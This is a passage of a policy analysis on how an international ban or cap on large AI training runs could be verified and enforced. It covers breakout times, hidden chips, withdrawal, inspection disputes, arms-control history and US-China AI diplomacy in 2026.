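Governments can lengthen breakout time by making the hardware harder to use. The table shows how long a state would take to get 100,000 H100-equivalents ready for a forbidden run under each of five options. The last row is an estimate by Scher and colleagues. The others are rough calculations that assume the state has no hidden chips.

| What happens to declared chips | What a cheat must do first | Time until the run can start | What gives the cheat away |
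|---|---|---|---|
| They keep running under monitoring | Change the work they do | Hours | Sensors, re-run checks or staff, any of which may miss it |
| They stay switched off | Restore the power | Hours to days | Any current in the power cable |
| They move to another country | Bring them back or seize them | Weeks to months | Chips leaving the site |
| Their owners destroy them, but chip factories stay open | Make new ones | About five months | AI chips on the production line |
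| Their owners destroy them and the factories close | Rebuild the chip industry | A decade or more | Construction of new factories |

The five-month figure is for China, whose factories need about three months to process a wafer. Accumulating 100,000 H100-equivalents would take another two months at Huawei's rate of shipments in early 2026, counting each chip as half an H100. An American company supplied by TSMC could probably do it faster.

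Switching chips off adds almost nothing to breakout time, but it makes a violation much easier to recognize. An unusual power reading from a working data center might have many innocent explanations, but a reading from one that should be off has very few. Other governments would then have nearly the whole run to respond, which is 117 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but less than three hours for one of 10²⁴.

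Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and closing factories but decided against it. They think inspectors could track chips and verify how they are used, and they doubt that the extra warning is clearly worth losing every service that runs on AI chips. Monitored use also gives countries a reason to join, because the draft denies AI chips to states that stay out.

They acknowledge the case for going further. If a state decided to ignore the agreement while its data centers were intact, others might have too little time to stop it. Their argument also depends on checks of chip use that mostly do not exist yet, so a treaty signed soon would probably begin with the draft's fallback of switching chips off.

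Destroying chips might be less effective in practice than in theory, because inspectors could supervise the destruction only of chips they knew about. A state with 200,000 hidden H100s could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days, however many declared chips it had destroyed. Its hidden chips would also be more valuable, since nobody else would have any. The last two options therefore help most after the search for existing chips has succeeded.

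Scher and colleagues also mention ways to speed up the response instead of slowing the breakout. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centers, or require new chips to have locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing a license. If they worked at all, these measures would take effect in minutes. They would also let either country shut down the other's AI services during an unrelated dispute, and the draft does not include them.

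### Would states simply cheat in secret?

Many people object that a government could sign the treaty and carry on in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice a project with many chips and researchers, and that whistleblowers might report it. They add that countries have no real incentive to cheat, since superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be much harder to notice, and that it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work.

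Some estimates of how large a secret project could be come from people working on Plan A, the slowdown proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In that scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and continue developing AI slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the planners' estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, gives a middle estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing capacity. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a diversion that starts a year before the deal. This figure doesn't account for the chance of detection.

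No one can test these judgments, which come from people who favor a deal, but they are still not very comforting. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, 0.5 percent would be 250,000, enough to pass the MIRI draft's limit in a little over an hour and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 47 days.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a secret project overtakes the lawful developers, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. That estimate doesn't apply to a ban, because a secret project under Plan A has to overtake lawful developers who are still advancing, and the MIRI draft would halt them.

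MIRI's answer is therefore convincing for large projects that take years, but less convincing for a stock of chips hidden before the treaty began. Enforcing a ban against such a stock would depend mainly on employees reporting it, spies and fear of the consequences. The claim that nobody gains from cheating also holds only if leaders share MIRI's view of the danger. A government that put the risk of extinction at 10 percent might sign the treaty and still be tempted to cheat if it thought its own scientists were more careful than its rival's.

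### Leaving in the open

A state can also break out openly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes this as the bigger danger, citing a co-author's estimate that a slowdown agreement has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening in its first ten years. Inspections would do little to prevent that, since a government can announce that it is leaving, as the United States did with the INF Treaty.

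The MIRI draft lets a member withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a phrase borrowed from older treaties. During those 12 months, the member must either move its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approves or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

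During the twelve-month notice period, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The notice period protects the other states only if the departing state gives up its hardware, and a state leaving in order to build superintelligence would have no reason to do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, pointing out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

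Chips that accumulate during a pause make an open withdrawal more dangerous. Plan A calls them "dry tinder" because they would make a resumed race faster than the one the deal had stopped. It proposes putting the new American data centers in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country could easily attack the other's sites and could not expect to defend its own, so each would destroy its own chips as it left to keep the other from taking them. Both would then fall back on smaller agreed reserves. The plan would remove the hardware without a war, but it relies on both powers placing their most valuable machines where a rival could seize them, and on Mongolia and Canada agreeing to host them.

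Another way to reduce the risk is to set an end date in advance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a limit on computation that would end after five years. During that time, members would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A government that dislikes the treaty may find it easier to wait for a known date than to withdraw. But every member would also know when to have its chips ready, and Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be long enough to make superintelligence safe.

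### After an alarm

Most alarms would be ambiguous. Inspectors might get an odd sensor reading, a count that is a few hundred chips short, or a tip about a building that turns out to be a cryptocurrency mine. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly harsh responses.

Inspectors would start by asking for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If that didn't settle the matter, they could concentrate their ordinary checks on the suspected organization, for example by testing more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. The prospect of extra checks would give operators a reason to keep good records. Inspectors could then ask to see more than the treaty normally allows. A program that usually reports only whether a company complied might report details as well, and as a last step foreign inspectors might read the code themselves.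 In an extreme case they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips while they investigated. Treaty members could also impose part of a penalty without full proof, so that a state could not profit from many small violations that were each too hard to prove.

This order makes sense if an investigation is quick compared with the breakout. At a very large site, it might be better to switch the chips off first and turn them back on if the investigation finds nothing, because nobody can undo a finished training run. But a power monitor like Kimpson's could raise thousands of false alarms a day at a large site, and shutting the whole site each time would keep it shut permanently. Pausing only the chips that triggered the alarm would disrupt the site much less.

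Governments might also make accusations in bad faith, to look inside a rival's laboratories or to disrupt its companies. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by requiring both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors, who may pass on only what concerns the agreement. In the 24 hours before inspectors enter, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, which would prevent harassment but also mean that guessing would rarely succeed. If analysts had 1,000 suspicious buildings and one of them hid a data center, 20 visits chosen at random would have a 2 percent chance of finding it.

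The Executive Council decides what counts as a violation. It can order more monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. But the vetoes that let the United States and China block inspections would also let them block findings against themselves. Both also have vetoes in the UN Security Council, where the draft would have states appeal before using force.

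The draft avoids the deadlock by letting any member take Protective Actions on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a member that sits on the Council can veto the verdict on its own action. In a dispute between the two main powers, each would judge its own evidence and use of force.

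That might be enough against a small state, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centers is hard to believe. In Gan's model, the other country responds more mildly by resuming its own development. This threat is more credible because carrying it out protects the country that made it, but doing so would also restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear program as precedents, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many centrifuges, and the airstrikes of June 2025, which led to inspectors losing access to the key sites. A government that attacked one suspected data center could likewise lose its inspectors' access to all the declared ones.

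## Would rival states allow inspection of hardware that has many lawful uses?

A government that let foreign inspectors into its data centers would show a rival the machines that serve its companies, hospitals, intelligence agencies and armed forces, so it might refuse even if it did not intend to cheat. Political scientists have studied such refusals in older arms talks. Their findings are discouraging for AI treaties in general, though a ban on large training runs avoids part of the difficulty.

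### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Deals to stop arms races are rare, even though arms races are expensive and a deal should leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom let inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors also learn things that would help the other side in a war. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a suspected state could remove that fear by allowing such inspections.

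They set out the argument in a mathematical model of two states. One is tempted to build a forbidden weapon, and the other monitors it and offers a reward for compliance. Leaving out a factor that makes future gains count for less, the first state will comply if:

chance of losing the reward × value of the reward ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of cheating

A state that cheats loses the reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because the deal then ends. If s is the chance that it succeeds in a given period and d is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded, its chance of losing the reward in that period is s + d(1 − s).

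Suppose the reward for complying is worth 10 on some scale, cheating costs 1, and an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. If success would bring a gain of 35, monitors need at least a 17 percent chance of noticing to deter cheating. They need 56 percent if the gain doubles to 70, or 50 percent if the gain stays at 35 but the chance of success doubles. Cheating on an AI ban looks hard to deter on both counts, since a government that believed in superintelligence would expect a very large gain from it, and better training methods keep making a forbidden run quicker and so more likely to succeed.

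Coe and Vaynman call the least monitoring that deters cheating the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum. Inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack, or restart the race, than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

In the model, two states could always make a deal if inspectors could learn whether each was complying and nothing else, however strong the temptation to cheat. Because monitoring would be perfect, the other side would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This is somewhat reassuring, given that a large data center could pass the MIRI draft's limit in under three hours. But the result assumes that complying has not slowed the honest state's response, and a country that had destroyed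 its chips would take much longer to catch up than one that had only switched them off.

A country can obstruct inspections for reasons other than hiding banned weapons and still be suspected of hiding them, as Iraq was. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. If China refused to open a military data center, American officials would have the same difficulty knowing why.

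States also resist inspection to hide weakness. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low Britain's stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. A government whose chip factories worked worse than its rivals believed would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

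The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes solve this problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access near its own stealth technology. It later proposed permanent access to only one factory, where a sensor would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of legal ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military was objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect its strength.

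### Telling lawful uses from forbidden ones

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, but some are much easier to control by treaty than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost.

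Low distinguishability means inspectors have to look more closely, and high integration means a close look reveals more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the worst cases, which combine the two, the "dead zone". They tested the idea on 24 military technologies, counting some more than once because their properties changed over time. The table adds up their results.

| Type of technology | Examples | Cases | Cases with some agreement | Typical checks |
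|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970 | 2 | 2 | Satellites, later also inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships, tanks, aircraft | 16 | 16 (victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries) | Intelligence, or inspections with strict limits |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Nuclear and chemical technology | 6 | 3 | Intrusive inspections |
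| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970 | 5 | 1 (the Biological Weapons Convention) | None |

States reached some agreement in all 18 cases where they could easily tell military from civilian uses, but in only 4 of the 11 where they could not. Distinguishability therefore seems to matter more than integration, at least for whether states agree on anything. But the sample is small, some of the agreements are modest, and Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, which leaves room for judgment.

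Talks on anti-satellite weapons show how arms control can fail when a technology has both peaceful and military uses and inspections could reveal secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a ban in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet side wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to check a ban could reveal too much about American space systems.

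Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too. Inspectors would have to see an AI system's code to tell what it is for, and armed forces and companies will use AI so widely that opening one system to inspectors could expose many others. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree to limit the use of such technologies instead of their possession. CNAS (2022) similarly concluded that a total ban on military AI is probably infeasible but that states might restrict particular uses, as they did with lasers that permanently blind people. Under such limits, states can respond only after someone has broken the rule. That may be tolerable for a drone strike, but advocates of a ban on superintelligence fear that it would then be too late.

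The forecast about AI, however, concerns military applications, and the data set leaves out components such as microprocessors. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs would need to know how many chips were training a model and for how long. They would not have to decide whether the project was military or civilian, because any run above the limit would be a violation.

How easy it is to tell permitted from forbidden use depends on the limit. The same chip can do both kinds of work, and its owner can switch it from one to the other within hours. Chips for both uses also come from the same factories. But a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes about 130,000 H100s, would be fairly easy to identify, much as battleships were hard to mistake for civilian ships. A run at MIRI's limit takes only about 130 H100s and would be harder to identify, like a fermenter that might be making vaccines or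 weapons. A strict ban would therefore be in the dead zone, while a loose one might be outside it.

A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier or harder to tell apart. Talks in 1964 on freezing the number of missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not, so American negotiators stopped demanding inspections. Chips that could run finished models but not train new ones would similarly make permitted uses easier to distinguish, if anyone could make them secure. Satellites, however, became harder to classify as they took on more jobs. AI chips seem to be doing the same as more hospitals, businesses and armies depend on them, which is a reason to expect inspections to become more sensitive.

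States could avoid the problem by banning the lawful uses too. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the 1920s could in principle have banned every motor vehicle, which would have made it easy to check that nobody was building tanks. Nobody was willing to give up cars and trucks. A ban on running any AI chips would be just as easy to check, but governments would probably be almost as unwilling to accept it.

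### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

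No technical calculation could have shown that seven visits a year were adequate and three were not. Suppose the instruments left 100 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a test. Three visits chosen at random would have had a 3 percent chance of including it, and seven would have had a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would have chosen better than at random, and even a small risk of exposure might have deterred a test. But each visit would also have been a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so agreeing on five visits might not have brought underground tests into the treaty they signed that year.

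The doubts were partly technical and partly political. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents of a ban stressed how small the remaining signal could be. Supporters replied that it would be difficult to dig such a cavity secretly in the right rock. This kind of evasion was possible, but neither side could prove how likely it was.

Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, expects the same argument over AI. Someone will always be able to describe a run that inspectors might miss, such as one that is spread over many small sites or uses a more efficient method. Some of these objections will be about real faults in a treaty. Others will be what he calls "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", demands that opponents make because they know the other side cannot meet them.

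### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that these difficulties compound one another, so improving one part of verification can make another worse. His example is an agreement milder than a ban, in which the United States and China keep developing AI but declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let monitors watch them. Each accepts this because it would rather have warning of the other's progress than be surprised.

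A regular report of how many chips each laboratory used would help monitors detect an undeclared run. It would also show how often a laboratory starts large experiments and how often its machines break down. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, it might show when the laboratory's next model was due. A government would also have to consider what a rival could learn later by applying better AI to the data it had stored.

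The government might therefore supply less data. The other side would then be less sure that the government was complying, and treaty opponents on that side would demand more intrusive checks. Those checks would increase the original fear of spying. Better analysis could detect cheating from less data, but it might not break this cycle because it could also extract more secrets from the same data.

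This argument is plausible but untested, and the INF Treaty is evidence that the cycle can be broken. The treaty's factory sensor gave less information than the original American proposal would have, yet it satisfied both sides. That was an easier case, though, because inspectors had to settle only one question about one object. To rule out a run at MIRI's limit, inspectors at a large data center would need a nearly complete record of what its chips did, but under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP they would need much less. The cycle should therefore be worst under the strictest treaties.

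A ban might also make some secrets less valuable. In Daley's example both countries are still racing, so each badly wants to know how fast the other is progressing. If neither could lawfully train a larger model, a stolen recipe for training one would be less useful, at least while the treaty held. Secrets about military and intelligence uses would stay just as valuable, because existing models would keep running.

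His proposals are meant to slow the cycle, and he does not claim they would stop it. He wants monitors to receive the evidence of compliance separated from everything else, and the inspected side to be able to check what they collected and kept. He calls this property filterability. Scientists from both countries would also test the equipment together before governments took positions on it, measuring what it detects and what information it leaks. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the 1996 test-ban treaty later used. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so the work would have to be done in short rounds.

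### What might make inspections acceptable

RAND and others are attempting what Daley wants when they propose confidential checks, such as re-running samples of work in a sealed facility. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that nobody has shown this works across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Until someone does, governments would have to rely more on rules about who may see what.

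A neutral organization could inspect the hardware and report only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could work if both sides trusted the organization, but Iraq's experience with the CIA shows why they might not. The MIRI draft reduces the need for trust by having the United States and China each run their own checks as well, but this brings a rival's officials closer to the hardware.

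Another option is to treat sensitive sites differently. The 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but left out military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases would have given the United States targeting information, so Iran might have rejected a deal that required it. They add that imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating.

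For AI, the risk of such an exception again depends on the limit. A military site with 10,000 H100s that is closed to inspectors would be a minor risk under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it could exceed MIRI's limit in little more than a day. The automated checks that the MIRI draft suggests for national security sites would therefore have to work very well, but they are among the least developed methods.

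Governments could also make membership more attractive. The MIRI draft rewards members with continued access to AI chips, which is a real incentive for countries that import them but a weaker one for the United States, whose companies design most of them. China is in between, because it makes chips but wants better ones. It would gain from a treaty that let it buy Nvidia's best chips, which American export controls now withhold, for use in monitored data centers. In November 2026, however, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

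Inspections can benefit the inspected state. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the IAEA's inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognized that inspections would let Moscow see that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce any temptation to attack it. A country that had stopped training larger models would similarly benefit from letting its rivals confirm this.

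The harder problem is that arms control usually saves money, while an AI ban would cost money. Coe and Vaynman begin with the $2.7 trillion that the world spent on its armed forces in 2016, most of which earned nothing. Developers of advanced AI, by contrast, expect customers to pay for it. A government would see a ban mainly as a loss unless it thought the next generation of models was dangerous, and no inspection design would change that. If it did think so, it would have much to gain from a ban and might accept inspections it would otherwise refuse.

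### How monitoring could be abused

A register of AI chips would also be a list of targets. The MIRI draft would give each side the location of the other's chips, and in some circumstances it would allow members to bomb AI hardware. Large commercial data centers are already visible from space, so registering them would reveal little. A hidden military site would be much easier to attack once it was listed, and the officials responsible for it would probably argue for leaving it off.

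Companies would worry more about theft. They would have to let inspectors near their code, their customers' data and, at chip factories, the yields they now keep secret. During negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and AI companies would presumably do the same. Their case is stronger in one respect, because a thief can use a stolen model file immediately but needs a factory to use a stolen chemical process.

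People inside a monitored country would have their own reasons to fear inspection. A government that can see what every large group of chips is doing could favor friendly companies or shut down a university project it disliked. If the checks covered what people ask AI models, it could also read their conversations. Daley's safeguards would help the inspected party hold the inspectors to their promises, but they would do little to protect users from their own government. That protection would depend on courts and narrow domestic laws, which are weaker in China than in the United States.

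Rival states may also worry that foreign chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about tracking features in 2025. China has good reason to object to a chip that reports its location to an American company, since the American government could demand the data. Tracking the chips in both countries and sharing the results would answer part of the objection, but it would not satisfy a government that feared a hidden off-switch in hardware its rival had designed.

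### What governments and companies have done in 2026

Support for slowing AI development has come mostly from inside the industry. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. In September, several company leaders also called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to their unreleased models, records and messages. This would give evaluators much more access than most arms treaties allow, but it would involve American companies admitting evaluators at home, not a government admitting inspectors from a rival state.

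Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. Leicht and Singer, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that President Donald Trump had shown no interest and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Some people argue that Trump could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflects China's fear that the United States wants to hold back the Chinese economy, and that China's position may change if Chinese companies find serious dangers in their own models.

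Later that month Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The announced terms on AI don't limit anyone's development and include nothing for inspectors to check. The phrase "super intelligence" is misleading, because Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a statement in which China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it.

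Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported his speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Bessent's account in Rediff, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this kind of limit on behavior, but neither side has said how it would check whether the other was complying.

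Many American opponents of AI arms control think inspections would not be worth having. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose it in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, argues that American courts would make companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It also argues that counting and capping a general-purpose technology as if it were a weapon is a category error.

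The first argument is serious, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it on a huge scale. But that convention had no inspectors. Unequal obedience is a reason to demand inspections, and a reason to reject a treaty only if inspections cannot work. The second argument is stronger against treaties covering all of AI than against a cap on training, because inspectors can count the chips needed for a very large run even if they cannot track how those chips are used. NIPP also claims that China strongly favors arms control because it is behind, which is hard to reconcile with China's response to the calls for a slowdown two months later.

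Chinese commentators have made a similar claim about the United States. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported claims in Chinese state media that Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls anyway. If each side takes the other's interest in limits as a sign of weakness, whichever side receives a proposal for inspections will see it as a trick.

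Attitudes could change quickly, however. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty created by domestic politics, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's "Jane Vaynman, *Enemies in Agreement*." Such an opening would be hard to predict and might not last. Leicht and Singer say the science of verification is still at an early stage, and the few million dollars a year in grants that Baker and colleagues counted would not pay for many joint tests. If the two governments decided next year that they wanted a ban, they would have to negotiate over equipment that neither had tried on the other.
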